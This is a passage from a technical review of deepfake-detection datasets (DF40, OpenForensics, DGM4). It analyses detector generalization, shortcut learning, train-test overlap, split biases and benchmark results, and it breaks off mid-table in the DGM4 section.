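The three scores above 0.99 are slightly inflated because the team also used those tests to choose which version of each detector to keep.

The detector trained on swaps loses 0.07 AUC when only the footage changes and 0.10 when only the method changes to reenactment. When both change, as with reenactment in Celeb-DF, it loses 0.33, compared with about 0.17 if the separate losses are added. For synthetic faces, it loses 0.35, compared with a sum of 0.25. A researcher who tests new methods and new footage separately will therefore underestimate the loss when both change.

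Yan and colleagues write this as R = f(g(D), k(D, F), h(F)), where R is the result, D the data domain and F the forgery method. The term k stands for effects that depend on both D and F at once. The formula restates the finding in general terms, and Yan and colleagues don't estimate any of its functions.

A detector trained on face swaps scores 0.810 on synthetic faces, but one trained on synthetic faces scores only 0.665 on swaps. The DF40 paper attributes this gap to synthetic pictures being fake everywhere, so a detector trained on them learns to rely on traces across the whole image and misses a forgery confined to the face. The paper tests this by rebuilding real pictures with a generator and then blending parts of the originals back in. Consistent with this explanation, detection scores were about 0.95 when the whole picture was machine-made, 0.70 to 0.73 when only the face was, and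 below 0.5 when only the mouth, nose or eyes were.

Newer detectors built on Xception brought little improvement. SRM, SPSL, RECCE and RFM each add something to it, such as an analysis of image frequencies. After training on swaps, their average AUCs over the three Celeb-DF columns ranged from 0.714 to 0.747, against 0.740 for plain Xception. CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match images with captions, reached 0.814 after the team fine-tuned it for this task.

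### One method against all the others

In the fourth protocol, the team trained Xception on one method at a time and tested it on all 31, in both pools. This produced 1,922 scores.

FaceSwap, the only method that uses no neural network, was the hardest to detect for detectors trained on other methods. A detector trained on FaceSwap scored 0.992 in the FaceForensics++ pool. None of the thirty other detectors scored above 0.58, and the one trained on SadTalker scored 0.37. FaceSwap is one of the four original FaceForensics++ methods, and Yan and colleagues describe its output as relatively poor, so training on better forgeries does not guarantee that a detector will catch older ones.

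Reenactment programs are much more alike. In the FaceForensics++ pool, detectors trained on any one of eight image-driven programs scored about 0.90 or higher on the other image-driven programs. Detectors trained on the ninth, HyperReenact, scored from 0.63 to 0.79. Wav2Lip changes only the mouth, and detectors trained on the same eight programs scored between 0.50 and 0.70 on it.

The family labels are an imperfect guide to how well a detector generalizes. A detector trained on FSGAN, a face swapper, scored between 0.78 and 1.00 on every reenactment method, probably because FSGAN reenacts the source face to match the target's pose before pasting it in.

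The FaceForensics++ pool may also contain a filing error. Its StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 scores agree to within 0.001 for all 31 detectors, although the two models build images differently. The detectors trained on these two sets also give nearly identical results on every test set. In the Celeb-DF pool, the detector trained on images labeled StyleGAN2 scores only 0.590 on StyleGAN2 but 0.994 on StyleGAN3. Most likely, both FaceForensics++ folders contain StyleGAN3 images, which would leave thirty distinct methods in that half of the grid.

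### Why a detector scored 0.006

The third protocol uses the nine separate sets. The table gives the AUC for Xception after training on each family, and for CLIP after training on synthesis, which gave CLIP its best result.

| Test set | Real source | Xception, swaps | Xception, reenactment | Xception, synthesis | CLIP, synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaceLab | UADFV | 0.882 | 0.705 | 0.497 | 0.745 |
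| HeyGen | VFHQ | 0.394 | 0.473 | 0.325 | 0.506 |
| Midjourney 6 | FFHQ | 0.384 | 0.459 | 0.472 | 0.534 |
| WhichFaceIsReal | FFHQ | 0.535 | 0.323 | 0.772 | 0.828 |
| StarGAN | CelebA | 0.577 | 0.492 | 0.777 | 0.946 |
| StarGANv2 | CelebA | 0.616 | 0.456 | 0.677 | 0.823 |
| StyleCLIP | CelebA | 0.426 | 0.006 | 0.984 | 0.929 |
| e4e | CelebA | 0.553 | 0.175 | 0.611 | 0.923 |
| CollabDiff | CelebA | 0.546 | 0.050 | 0.997 | 0.983 |

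An AUC of 0.006 on StyleCLIP means that the detector separates the two classes almost perfectly but reverses the labels. SPSL, RECCE and RFM scored 0.002, 0.005 and 0.009 after the same training, so the result is not specific to Xception.

Yan and colleagues trace this to sharpness. The real frames of FaceForensics++ have more fine detail than the reenacted ones, so a detector can do well in training with the rule "blurry means fake". In the StyleCLIP set, the fakes have more fine detail than the real CelebA photographs. For example, suppose sharpness is 10 for real training frames and 6 for fakes. If the test set has real photographs at 6 and fakes at 10, the rule ranks every real-fake pair wrongly.

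The team's evidence is a set of frequency plots comparing FaceForensics++ with fakes from LIA, one of the reenactment programs, and CelebA with fakes from StyleCLIP. The difference in detail runs in opposite directions in the two comparisons, as the explanation requires. The team didn't test the explanation directly by blurring the StyleCLIP pictures and running the detector again. Their training procedure already blurred half of the pictures at random and varied the JPEG quality, so if sharpness is the cause, these usual remedies were too weak to remove its effect.

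DF40 also tested real faces that were passed through SimSwap without changing the identity, then sharpened with GFPGAN, a program that restores detail in faces. A detector that relies on sharpness as a sign of a real face should have done worse on the sharpened versions, but the AUC of a detector trained on LIA rose from 0.746 to 0.988. GFPGAN is itself a generative model and probably leaves traces that could outweigh the effect of sharpness. So "blurry means fake" explains the StyleCLIP result well, but it isn't the only thing these detectors learned.

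The high scores in the same table deserve equal suspicion. Xception trained on synthetic faces has an AUC of 0.984 on StyleCLIP and 0.997 on CollabDiff. It may have recognised traces that generators have in common, or it may have learned a shortcut that happened to give the right labels. A shortcut that gives an AUC of 0.006 in one test can give 0.994 in another, but only the low score looks odd enough to investigate.

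### How much fifty HeyGen videos can settle

HeyGen is a commercial service that makes a digital avatar speak a script the customer types. It is one of the most realistic methods in DF40 but contributes only 50 fake videos, one of the smallest sets. DeepFaceLab contributes 100, which the DF40 team made from 50 real videos by swapping each pair of people in both directions. Both programs handle one pair of faces at a time, and the team found them too slow to run on a larger scale.

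With so few videos, the AUC itself is uncertain. A common approximation for its standard error, due to Hanley and McNeil, is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀),

where A is the AUC, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of fake and real videos, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Xception's AUC on HeyGen was 0.704 after training on swaps, reenactments and synthetic faces together. With A = 0.70 and 50 videos of each kind, Q₁ is 0.538, Q₂ is 0.576 and the standard error comes to 0.052. The true value could easily be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80. Taking more frames from each video helps very little, because frames from one video look nearly the same.

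That is enough to show that the detector does better than guessing, but not to rank detectors with similar scores. The larger version of CLIP scored 0.784 after the same training, 0.08 above Xception. If the two detectors made independent errors, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.07. Both were tested on the same videos, so the real figure is lower, but probably not low enough to make the lead conclusive. To get the standard error of a single AUC down to 0.01, the team would have needed about 1,350 videos of each kind.

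Pereira, Ransom and Mitchell (2026) found the same problem in *When Are Predictions Enough?* They trained a simple classifier on the internal features of four DF40 detectors. Rescaling those features changed the average score over eight test sets by 0.0004, but raised the score on HeyGen from 0.78 to 0.82.

### CLIP, and images that aren't faces

Training on all three families together gives the best overall results in the DF40 paper. Over twelve test sets (three from Celeb-DF plus the nine separate ones), Xception averaged 0.644, the smaller CLIP model 0.814 and the larger one 0.898.

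Yan and colleagues attribute CLIP's better detection of fakes to its pre-training. They argue that it had already learned what real faces look like from a huge range of pictures, so it relied less on accidental features of a thousand YouTube videos. Their evidence is two-dimensional maps of each network's internal features. For the Midjourney set, they had generated men and women of four racial groups, and CLIP's features formed separate clusters for these groups, while Xception's didn't. The maps show that CLIP represents more about a face, but not that this is why it detects fakes better. A network that encodes race could also use it in the wrong way.

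The team also tried the detectors on GenImage, which contains general pictures such as animals and objects instead of faces. After training on all three families, Xception scored 0.535, which is close to guessing, and the larger CLIP scored 0.746. The choice of training fakes mattered a great deal:

| Larger CLIP model, trained on | Average AUC on GenImage |
|---|---|
| Face swaps | 0.564 |
| Reenactment | 0.493 |
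| Whole-face synthesis | 0.815 |
| All three | 0.746 |

A detector trained on wholly synthetic faces can therefore detect wholly synthetic pictures of other things, at least to some extent. Adding 21 swapping and reenactment methods to the training data made it worse at this. The version trained on synthetic faces alone performed unevenly across generators, scoring 0.992 on BigGAN pictures, 0.729 on those from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.591 on Midjourney's. GenImage's real and fake pictures also differ in compression and size, which may have raised or lowered these scores.

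A detector trained on many methods can still do poorly on older ones. The larger CLIP model, trained on all three DF40 families, had an AUC of 0.753 on the original Face2Face fakes of FaceForensics++ and 0.717 on the NeuralTextures ones, even though the real videos behind those fakes come from the same pool as its training data and both programs date from 2019 or earlier. It scored above 0.97 on the two original face-swapping methods, DeepFakes and FaceSwap. DF40 includes FaceSwap and several close relatives of the DeepFakes program, but neither Face2Face nor NeuralTextures.

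### Test images in the training list

DF40's download includes lists of training and test files, one of which is a combined training list for the whole dataset. In November 2026, Pereira and colleagues compared this list with eight of the nine separate test sets. Counting one frame per video, the eight sets had 17,925 images, and 11,886 of them (66%) were also in the combined training list. The overlap included both real and fake images. It covered all of Midjourney, StyleCLIP and DeepFaceLab, nearly all of CollabDiff, and about half of WhichFaceIsReal and HeyGen, but no images from StarGAN.

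Anyone who trains on the combined list and tests on these sets is partly testing on training data. The lists for single families have no such overlap, so most results in the DF40 paper are unaffected. It is less clear whether the overlap affects the 0.898 average. The paper says that model was trained only on FaceForensics++ fakes, which would rule out the overlap. But the released CLIP model that Pereira and colleagues examined was trained on the combined list, which includes all the Midjourney test images. Oddly, it still scored only 0.697 on them.

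A simple classifier that combined the features of six DF40 detectors averaged 0.966 when its own training data included the overlapping images. It averaged 0.898 when it was trained only on the other seven test sets, with any copies of the images under test removed. The two setups differ in other ways, so the overlap may not account for the whole gap.

The audit also found smaller faults. The 4,000 test images for StarGANv2 include only 1,024 distinct pictures. Nine source files in the researchers' copy were empty. The researchers couldn't reproduce the published results for e4e or for detectors trained on editing, and left both out. The 21 released detectors they tested had average AUCs between 0.36 and 0.88 across the eight sets.

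### Later uses and extensions

Many researchers now use DF40 as an additional test for detectors trained on FaceForensics++. *DBCF* (2026) and *Tutor-Student Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both do this alongside the older Celeb-DF and DFDC tests. The second calls it a "cross-method" test within the same data domain, which is accurate when the DF40 fakes come from FaceForensics++ videos. *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* trains on one of DF40's four families and tests on all of them. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) uses the Celeb-DF half of DF40 as a timeline of generators.

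"AUC on DF40" therefore refers to several different measurements. *Can a World Model Predict a Deepfake Video?* (2026) reports video-level AUC for eight face swappers only, while the original paper reports frame-level AUC for whole families of generators. Even an average over one family can hide large differences between sets. SBI is a detector trained without real deepfakes, on photographs blended with slightly altered copies of themselves. In the DF40 paper, its average AUC on synthetic faces was 0.678 in the FaceForensics++ pool, but in *Fine-Grained DINO Tuning with Dual Supervision for Face Forgery Detection* (2025), its AUC ranges from 0.23 to 0.98 across sets of synthetic faces.

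Qin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built on DF40 in *Towards Interactive Deepfake Analysis* because they wanted a system that could explain in words why a face looks fake. They dropped the methods with too few images, which left 32, only one of them for editing, so they ran StarGAN, StarGANv2 and StyleCLIP again to make more edited faces. Their dataset, DFA-Instruct, has 127,300 face images and 891,600 questions and answers about them. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions of visible flaws after being told the type of forgery, and the researchers corrected the descriptions in the test set by hand.

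Qin and colleagues took a general image-and-text model and trained it further on this material. The resulting model, DFA-GPT, told real from fake with 95.2% accuracy and chose the right category out of five 92.7% of the time. CLIP, with only its last layer trained on the task, scored 88.4% and 81.5%. GPT-4V, with no training on the task, scored 59.8% and 20.1%, and the second score is about what random guessing would give. The training and test sets contain different people but the same generators and real sources, so we can't tell from the 95.2% whether DFA-GPT relies on sharpness or some other shortcut.

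*DeepfakeGenome* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest extension of DF40, and several of the same researchers worked on both. It merges DF40 with other datasets and adds eight recent text-to-image models to reach 100 methods and two million images. For the task of identifying the program behind a fake, the researchers kept DF40's main idea, training on 36 methods applied to FaceForensics++ and testing on 34 of those methods applied to Celeb-DF.

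For plain detection, Wang and colleagues trained detectors on the original four FaceForensics++ methods and tested them on 59 methods from outside DF40. LSDA, which isn't built on CLIP, had the highest average AUC, at 0.729. Effort, which is built on CLIP, averaged 0.675, and an ordinary fine-tuned CLIP averaged 0.664. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's advantage doesn't hold up, and suggest that such a large model overfits when trained on data as simple as FaceForensics++. That would also fit the DF40 results, where CLIP did best after training on many more methods.

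The averages depend heavily on which methods are tested, though. Of the 59 methods, 39 generate whole faces, and on those Effort scored 0.574 against LSDA's 0.751. Effort led on the other three families, with 0.934 against 0.803 on reenactment, 0.902 against 0.686 on swaps and 0.842 against 0.655 on editing. If the four families counted equally, Effort would average 0.81 and LSDA 0.72.

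## OpenForensics: new faces pasted into web photographs

Most of the real faces in the datasets described so far come from videos, usually with one person in the frame. *OpenForensics* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) starts instead from ordinary photographs, many of them showing several people. Its task is also harder than labelling an already cropped face, because the detector gets the whole picture and has to find each face, outline it and mark it as real or forged.

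Le and colleagues mainly criticized the video datasets for repetition. Those datasets contain short clips cut from long videos, with several fakes made from each clip, so the same backgrounds recur and a network can adapt to them. By their count, OpenForensics has 45,473 distinct real scenes, more than 45 times as many as FaceForensics++ or Celeb-DF.

### Where the photographs come from

The photographs come from Open Images, a Google collection of about nine million pictures with labels for the objects in them. Google gathered them from the photo site Flickr without searching for particular topics, and took only pictures under a Creative Commons Attribution licence. This licence suits OpenForensics because it lets anyone copy and alter a picture as long as they credit its maker. But it comes from the photographer and covers copyright, so it does not show whether the people in the picture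 would agree to having their faces replaced.

Le and colleagues removed images without people and images whose only faces were on banknotes, books, magazines, cartoons, sketches, dolls, robots or sculptures, which left the 45,473 photographs. They did not require uncovered, nearly frontal faces, as FaceForensics++ did, so hands, hats and other people's heads partly cover some faces, as in real snapshots. A scene-recognition network classed 63.7% of the images as indoor. Each image contains 2.9 faces on average, and Le and colleagues report an even split between male and female faces.

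The project page, *OpenForensics Dataset*, lists a similar licence, Creative Commons Attribution 4.0. The release record, *OpenForensics* (2021), dates version 1.0.0 to 13 October 2021 and lists 56.4 GB of files.

### How the program replaces a face

The forgery program works through a photograph one face at a time:

1. It finds each face and decides whether it can replace it, judging by conditions such as the size of the face, the quality of the image and the amount of blur. It also leaves some suitable faces alone at random.
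2. It turns the face into a latent vector, a list of numbers from which a generator can rebuild it, and changes those numbers by random amounts.
3. A GAN turns the altered vector into a new face, 512 pixels wide.
4. The program moves the new face into the pose of the old one.
5. It cuts out either the region inside the facial landmarks or the entire face, and pastes it in with Poisson blending, as in the DeepFakes videos of FaceForensics++. A colour-adaptation step reduces any remaining mismatch in skin tone.
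6. An Xception network trained to tell real faces from fake ones judges the result. If it takes the face for real, the program puts it into the photograph. If not, the program throws the face away and generates another.

The face swaps in OpenForensics use faces that don't belong to real people. The DeepFakes method in FaceForensics++ needs a new model for each pair of people, but the OpenForensics program can produce any number of new faces without further training.

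Le and colleagues cite two models for step 3, InterFaceGAN and ALAE, both published in 2020. InterFaceGAN controls the faces that an existing GAN produces, for instance by making them older. Its developers demonstrated it on StyleGAN and an earlier GAN from the same laboratory. ALAE is an autoencoder trained like a GAN. It can turn a photograph into a latent vector and back, and its version for faces uses StyleGAN's generator.

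### What a detector could pick up from this

The pipeline probably affects what a detector learns in ways that have little to do with forgery in general. The effects below are inferences from how the pipeline works, and Le and colleagues did not test them.

All the forged faces come from closely related generators, in effect relatives of StyleGAN, and go through the same blending step. A detector trained on OpenForensics therefore gets no training examples of reenactment, diffusion-model output or swaps onto a real person's identity. The DF40 results suggest how much these gaps can matter.

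Step 6 also makes the fakes especially hard for the Xception classifier to detect. If Xception caught nine fakes out of ten, the program would generate ten faces on average for each one it kept, and the kept face would lack the traces Xception relies on. Xception may therefore look worse on OpenForensics than it would on an unfiltered set, and a network that relies on different traces may look better. The filtering also leaves the training data without the crude fakes that Xception would easily catch.

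Small and blurred faces are likely to be real, because step 1 rejects them as candidates for forgery. Suppose 30 of 100 faces are tiny and untouched, and 44 of the other 70 are forged. A detector can classify the 30 tiny faces correctly without looking for any trace of forgery. The generator may strengthen this bias, because a face made at 512 pixels and shrunk to fit a 150-pixel gap can be sharper than the photograph around it. If detectors use this cue, they are following the opposite of the "blurry means fake" rule in DF40.

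This last effect matters more because the dataset contains few untouched photographs, and perhaps none. Le and colleagues list 70,325 distinct fake images, which is exactly the number of images in the training, validation and first test sets combined. So the real class consists mainly of faces that the program left unchanged in pictures where it replaced another face. The program skipped some of these faces at random, which makes them good comparisons, but it skipped the rest because they failed the check.

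### The four sets

Le and colleagues write that they divided the 70,325 images at random into training, validation and "test-development" sets in a ratio of 60:10:30. A fourth set, "test-challenge", contains 45,000 images that they degraded on purpose. The shares and averages in this table follow from their counts:

| Set | Images | Real faces | Forged faces | Forged share | Real faces per image | Forged faces per image |
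|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 44,122 | 85,392 | 65,972 | 44% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Validation | 7,308 | 4,786 | 10,566 | 69% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Test-development | 18,895 | 21,071 | 28,670 | 58% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Test-challenge | 45,000 | 49,218 | 68,452 | 58% | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The published totals contain two small errors. The real and forged faces in the test-development set add up to nine fewer than the total given for that set, and the overall number of real faces is missing a digit and should be about 160,467. Neither error is large enough to affect the shares.

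With this many images, a random split should give each set nearly the same share of forged faces, but the shares clearly differ, so something other than chance seems to have shaped the sets. The number of forged faces per image hardly changes from set to set, while the number of real faces per image is almost three times as high in training as in validation. Photographs of crowds may have ended up mostly in the training set, or whoever labelled the validation set may have skipped more of the faces in the background.

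This shift in the share of forged faces affects detectors' scores. If a detector catches 90% of forged faces and wrongly flags 10% of real ones, 87% of the faces it flags in the training set will be forged, compared with 95% in the validation set. More than two-thirds of the validation faces are forged, so a cut-off tuned on them will tend to give too many false alarms where forgeries are less common.

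Versions of the same photograph may also appear in more than one set. The 70,325 images come from at most 45,473 photographs, so at least 24,852 are additional versions of a photograph already in use. Le and colleagues divided the images into sets and describe no step that keeps versions of one photograph together. If they divided them at random in roughly the stated proportions, two versions of a photograph would land in different sets about half the time. Both would share the same background and any faces the program had left unchanged in both. FaceForensics++ avoids this by dividing the source videos first. Nobody seems to have measured the overlap in OpenForensics, and until somebody does, it would be wise to treat scores on test-development as somewhat inflated.

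The test-challenge images probably share the problem. Their forged share and number of faces per image are almost identical to those of test-development, which suggests that Le and colleagues made them by degrading test-development images. The degradations come in three strengths, applied singly or mixed, and range from the plausible to the bizarre:

- changes of hue, saturation, brightness or contrast, and conversion to greyscale
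- pixelation and colour quantisation
- JPEG compression, noise, missing pixels, elastic deformation and "jigsaw" distortion
- blurring, sharpening and embossing
- artificial fog, cloud, sun, frost, snow and rain

Phones and social networks compress, blur and recolour pictures, but they seldom emboss them or cut them up like a jigsaw. A score on this set therefore measures robustness to a broad mix of distortions, only some of which are likely to occur on a platform.

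### How well people did in 2021

Le and colleagues ran a study with 200 participants, 80 of whom were deepfake researchers. They compared OpenForensics with FaceForensics++, DFDC, Celeb-DF and DeeperForensics, a face-swap dataset that uses footage of hired actors, and drew 600 images at random from each.

In one task, participants saw only forged heads and rated how real they looked, from 1 ("clearly fake") to 5 ("clearly real"). In another, they saw equal numbers of real and forged heads and labeled each as real or forged.

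| Dataset | Mean realism of the fakes (1 to 5) | Correct real-or-fake answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenForensics | 4.0 | 59.7% |
| Celeb-DF | 3.2 | 68.7% |
| DFDC | 2.8 | 72.0% |
| FaceForensics++ | 1.3 | 82.0% |
| DeeperForensics | 2.8 | 82.9% |

People did only a little better on OpenForensics than the 50% they would get by guessing. This is probably partly because step 6 of the pipeline removes fakes that a network can spot, which will include some that look wrong to people. The comparison is also between still photographs and video frames, which tend to be softer and more compressed. The results date from 2021 and cover GAN faces of that time, so they are a poor guide to how people would do on newer fakes.

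The experts recognised fakes better than the other participants, but on FaceForensics++ they mistook real faces for fakes when the picture had low quality, resolution or contrast. Le and colleagues put this down to overconfidence and a belief that GANs produce such faces. Detectors trained on face crops from OpenForensics later made a similar mistake.

The last task used 160 whole photographs, each with several people, and participants had to say how many of the faces were forged. They were right 86% of the time when no faces were forged. Accuracy fell as the number of forged faces rose, and reached zero when there were more than seven. Because the task required an exact count, someone who spotted seven fakes out of eight got no credit, so participants may still have spotted some of the fakes in photographs where accuracy was zero.

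### The 2021 benchmark

The machine benchmark tests twelve general-purpose networks for finding and outlining objects, which Le and colleagues trained on OpenForensics for twelve passes through the data. All twelve use the same underlying image network, so the benchmark compares ways of finding objects. Ten draw a box around each face and an outline inside it, while SOLO and SOLO2 draw only outlines.

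The score is average precision (AP) on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over a range of requirements for how closely the predicted region must match the true one. These are the results for boxes from six of the ten:

| Network | Test-development | Test-challenge |
|---|---|---|
| BlendMask | 87.0 | 53.9 |
| CenterMask | 85.5 | 0.03 |
| PolarMask | 85.0 | 51.7 |
| CondInst | 84.0 | 52.7 |
| Mask R-CNN | 79.2 | 42.1 |
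| YOLACT++ | 72.9 | 53.7 |

BlendMask came first on both sets but lost 33 points on the degraded images. At its best cut-off on test-development, about 2% of the faces it reported were wrong and it missed about 6% of the faces it should have found. On test-challenge those figures were 27% and 37%. YOLACT++ rose from ninth of the ten on the clean images to second on the degraded ones, so the ranking on clean images was a poor guide to which network would hold up.

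CenterMask fell from second place to a score near zero. Le and colleagues attribute this to noise in its output. Because CenterMask is built much like the other networks, such a complete collapse looks more like a fault in one trained model than a property of its design.

Even on clean images, all the networks scored lower on small faces than on large ones. BlendMask, for example, scored 88.0 on large faces and 32.7 on small ones. Every network of this kind has difficulty with small objects, but if the forgery program seldom alters small faces, the networks also had few small forgeries to learn from. The benchmark can't separate these two possible causes.

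Every network scored below 60 on the degraded images, so Le and colleagues concluded that the problem was far from solved. Later work suggests that much of the gap came from how the networks were trained.

### COMICS and the effect of damaged training images

Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2023) argued in *COMICS* that networks designed to tell dogs from cars are not well suited to telling real faces from forged ones. Their method, COMICS, adds training objectives to an existing network, in this case BlendMask. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar internal descriptions to things of the same class and different ones to things of different classes.

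COMICS applies the idea at two scales. At the coarse scale, it makes two differently altered copies of each picture and trains the network to give similar descriptions to faces with the same label and different descriptions to real and forged faces. At the fine scale, it compares pixels. The network learns to describe the replaced area of a forged face differently from the untouched area around it, and to describe the corresponding areas of a real face alike. Zhang and colleagues ignore pixels within two pixels of the border, because blending makes them unreliable examples of either area. COMICS also has a filter that brings out fine detail, where traces of forgery often appear.

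The full method scored 88.2 on test-development and 74.6 on test-challenge, against 87.0 and 53.9 for plain BlendMask. Zhang and colleagues credit the contrastive learning with capturing better traces of forgery, but their own breakdown points mainly to something simpler:

| Version of BlendMask | Test-development | Test-challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.0 | 53.9 |
| With altered training images only | 88.4 | 73.1 |
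| With the fine-detail filter only | 88.8 | 67.5 |
| With contrastive learning only | 88.9 | 69.0 |
| All three | 88.2 | 74.6 |

Altering the training images accounted for 19 of the 21 points gained on the degraded set. The alterations were changes of colour, sharpness and contrast, conversion to greyscale, blocked-out squares, shrinking and re-enlarging, and two kinds of noise. Several of these closely resemble the damage in test-challenge, so a network trained this way has already seen images much like those in the test. This training is sensible for real use, but it means that the 2021 score of 53.9 mostly reflected the lack of degraded images in training. It also makes a score of 74.6 weaker evidence than it seems of how well the network would handle unfamiliar kinds of damage.

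On the clean images, every version with at least one of the additions scored between 88.2 and 88.9. These differences are too small to rank the methods, especially if the sets share photographs.

The COMICS results mistakenly list PolarMask's scores for YOLACT++ on both test sets. The correct YOLACT++ scores are the 72.9 and 53.7 that Le and colleagues originally reported.

### The single-face crops

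Many people who train a detector "on OpenForensics" use a derived Kaggle dataset, "Deepfake and real images", instead of the original photographs. It contains about 190,000 single faces, cropped to 256 by 256 pixels and labelled real or fake. The crops are easier to handle, but the detector again judges one ready-cropped face at a time, which is the task Le and colleagues wanted to move beyond. The crops also have their own training, validation and test sets.

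Nakib, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *PairCLIP-SWA*, trained a detector based on CLIP on these crops. As usual, they kept the version saved during training that did best on the validation set. It scored 98.4% on the 39,428 validation images but 88.9% on the 10,905 test images. On the test images, it still caught 98.7% of the fakes, but it labelled 21.1% of the real faces fake, which accounted for 1,143 of its 1,216 errors.

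They then tried a version made by averaging the network's weights over the later part of training. It had the lowest accuracy on the validation set, 97.7%, but reached 94.8% on the test set. Real faces labelled fake fell from 1,143 to 275, while missed fakes rose from 73 to 296. Choosing by validation accuracy had therefore led them to the version that did worse on the test set.

Nakib and colleagues suggest that the first version of their network had learned to treat damaged pictures as fake. They show a sample of ten test images in which it mistook two real ones for fakes, a very noisy crowd scene and a portrait with a strong magenta cast. They had altered the training images only with mirror-image flips, so the network had no practice with noise or colour casts. They have not yet tested the explanation by damaging real and fake training images in the same way and checking whether the errors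 disappear.

They also describe the test images as another sample from the same source as the validation images, which looks mistaken. The developer adarshcod30, documenting a different detector trained on the crops in *OpenForensics Deepfake Detector (v1)*, notes that the test images have added noise, blur, blocking and loss of colour, while the training and validation images do not. The images in test-challenge have the same kinds of damage, so the crops' test set probably comes from there. That would explain the drop in accuracy, since these detectors were trained on clean faces and tested on damaged ones.

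The second detector, which combines two older image networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16, and does not use CLIP, made the same kind of error. It recognised 98.4% of real faces on the validation set but only 82.5% on the test set. On a scale where 1 means certainly real, nine out of ten real faces in the validation set scored at least 0.975, while one in ten in the test set scored below 0.138, meaning the detector rejected them with high confidence. This is an individual developer's model and not from a research paper, but the same error in two detectors of different design is better evidence than either result alone.

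If blur and small size hint at "real" in OpenForensics, a detector that relied on that hint would tend to label damaged faces as real. Both detectors tended to label them as fake, so there is no sign that they relied mainly on the hint when judging the crops. The hint may still matter in the full photographs, where faces keep their original size, or for blur as distinct from noise and colour casts.

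Researchers also use OpenForensics to test detectors trained on other datasets, and its two versions are easy to confuse. Barot and Lin (2026), in *TruEye*, built a detector that separates the people in a picture from the scene and judges each. They trained it on their own dataset and tested it on OpenForensics, where it beat three other recent detectors. They describe OpenForensics as varied scenes with several faces each, but they almost certainly tested on the cropped version. They count 95,134 synthetic and 95,201 real images, and subtracting the cropped version's validation and test images leaves exactly 70,001 of each class, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

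A crop of a single face contains hardly any scene, so the test gives little evidence of how TruEye handles the pictures it was designed for. The fakes were also more familiar than the word "unseen" implies, because Barot and Lin's synthetic training images include output from StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, the family of generators used to make the OpenForensics faces.

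## DGM4: altered news photographs and captions

A real photograph of a politician at a banquet becomes misleading if its caption describes a riot. DGM4 labels this pairing of image and caption fake, whereas the datasets described so far would label the photograph real because their labels apply only to the image.

Shao, Wu and Liu (2023) built DGM4 from news photographs and their captions. The name abbreviates the title of their paper, *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation*, and the 4 stands for its four Ms. A detector receives a photograph with its caption and must decide whether the pair is fake, name the kind of alteration, draw a box around the altered face and mark the altered words.

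### Photographs from four news outlets

The pairs come from VisualNews, a collection of captioned pictures from The Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and The Washington Post. The team wanted news about people, since false stories about politicians and celebrities can do a lot of harm. A longer account by Shao, Wu and colleagues (2023), *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation and Beyond*, describes three filters:

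- A face detector removed photographs without a clearly visible face and limited the number of faces in each picture.
- Captions needed between 5 and 30 words, including a verb.
- CLIP scored how well each picture matched its caption, and pairs below 0.2 dropped out.

The last filter probably makes forgeries easier to detect in DGM4 than in real use. News sites often illustrate a story with an archive portrait or another loosely related picture, and the filter removed the loosest of these pairs from the real class. A poor match between picture and caption is therefore a better sign of forgery in DGM4 than on a news site. In the loose matches that remained, the team's own detector, HAMMER, tended to mark genuine words as altered, often when the caption reported somebody's comments or intentions, which a photograph can't show.

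### Two ways to alter a face and two ways to alter a caption

To swap a face, the program uses either SimSwap or InfoSwap to replace the largest face in the photograph with a random face from CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution selection of the CelebA celebrity pictures. The caption keeps the original person's name. To check quality, the program counts the faces again with the face detector, which often can't find a badly swapped face.

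Before an expression is changed, a classifier labels the face as positive (happy) or negative (angry, disgusted, fearful, sad or surprised). It labels a neutral face by its second most likely emotion. HFGI or StyleCLIP, both GAN-based face editors, then changes the expression to the opposite category. HFGI turns a "smile" attribute up or down, while StyleCLIP follows a short text such as "an angry face". Poisson blending merges the edited face into the photograph. All four image programs date from 2022 or earlier.

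To swap a caption, the program finds the first person named in it and looks for another caption that names the same person but means something different. A picture of a prime minister shaking hands might get a caption about the same prime minister's resignation. The program ignores names in the possessive, because a photograph captioned with "Obama's lawyer" may not show Obama. It also rejects a caption if its own photograph closely resembles the original, since both may show the same event and the new caption could be true. Phrases that differ from the original caption, including dates and places, are labelled fake.

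The fourth alteration reverses a caption's sentiment. A sentiment classifier found 21,194 positive and 19,602 negative captions in the pool, and the team left out the neutral ones. One language model deletes the emotional words from a caption, and another, B-GST, writes new ones with the opposite tone, so that "greeted" might become "detained". The program keeps the new caption only if the classifier labels it with the opposite sentiment.

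Each photograph is original, has a face swapped or has a facial expression changed, and each caption is original, swapped or rewritten. Eight of the nine possible combinations are fake. Shao and colleagues applied JPEG compression, blur and similar distortions to the images in a random half of the pool. Because the pool includes the originals, the distortions should not reveal which pairs are fake.

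DGM4 divides its image-caption pairs into training, validation and test sets in a ratio of about 7:1:2, keeping all versions of one original pair in the same set. Captions that also appeared elsewhere were removed from the validation and test sets. The paper describes no step to keep each person in a single set, so the same politician can appear in both training and test pictures.

### Counting the fakes

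DGM4 has 230,000 pairs of news photographs and captions, of which 77,426 are original and 152,574 are fake. The fakes include 123,133 altered images (66,722 with swapped faces and 56,411 with changed expressions) and 62,134 altered captions (43,546 swapped and 18,588 rewritten). These add up to more than the number of fakes because 32,693 pairs have both an altered image and an altered caption.

| Photograph | Caption | Pairs | Share of dataset |
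|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 77,426 | 33.7% |
| Altered | Original | 90,440 | 39.3% |
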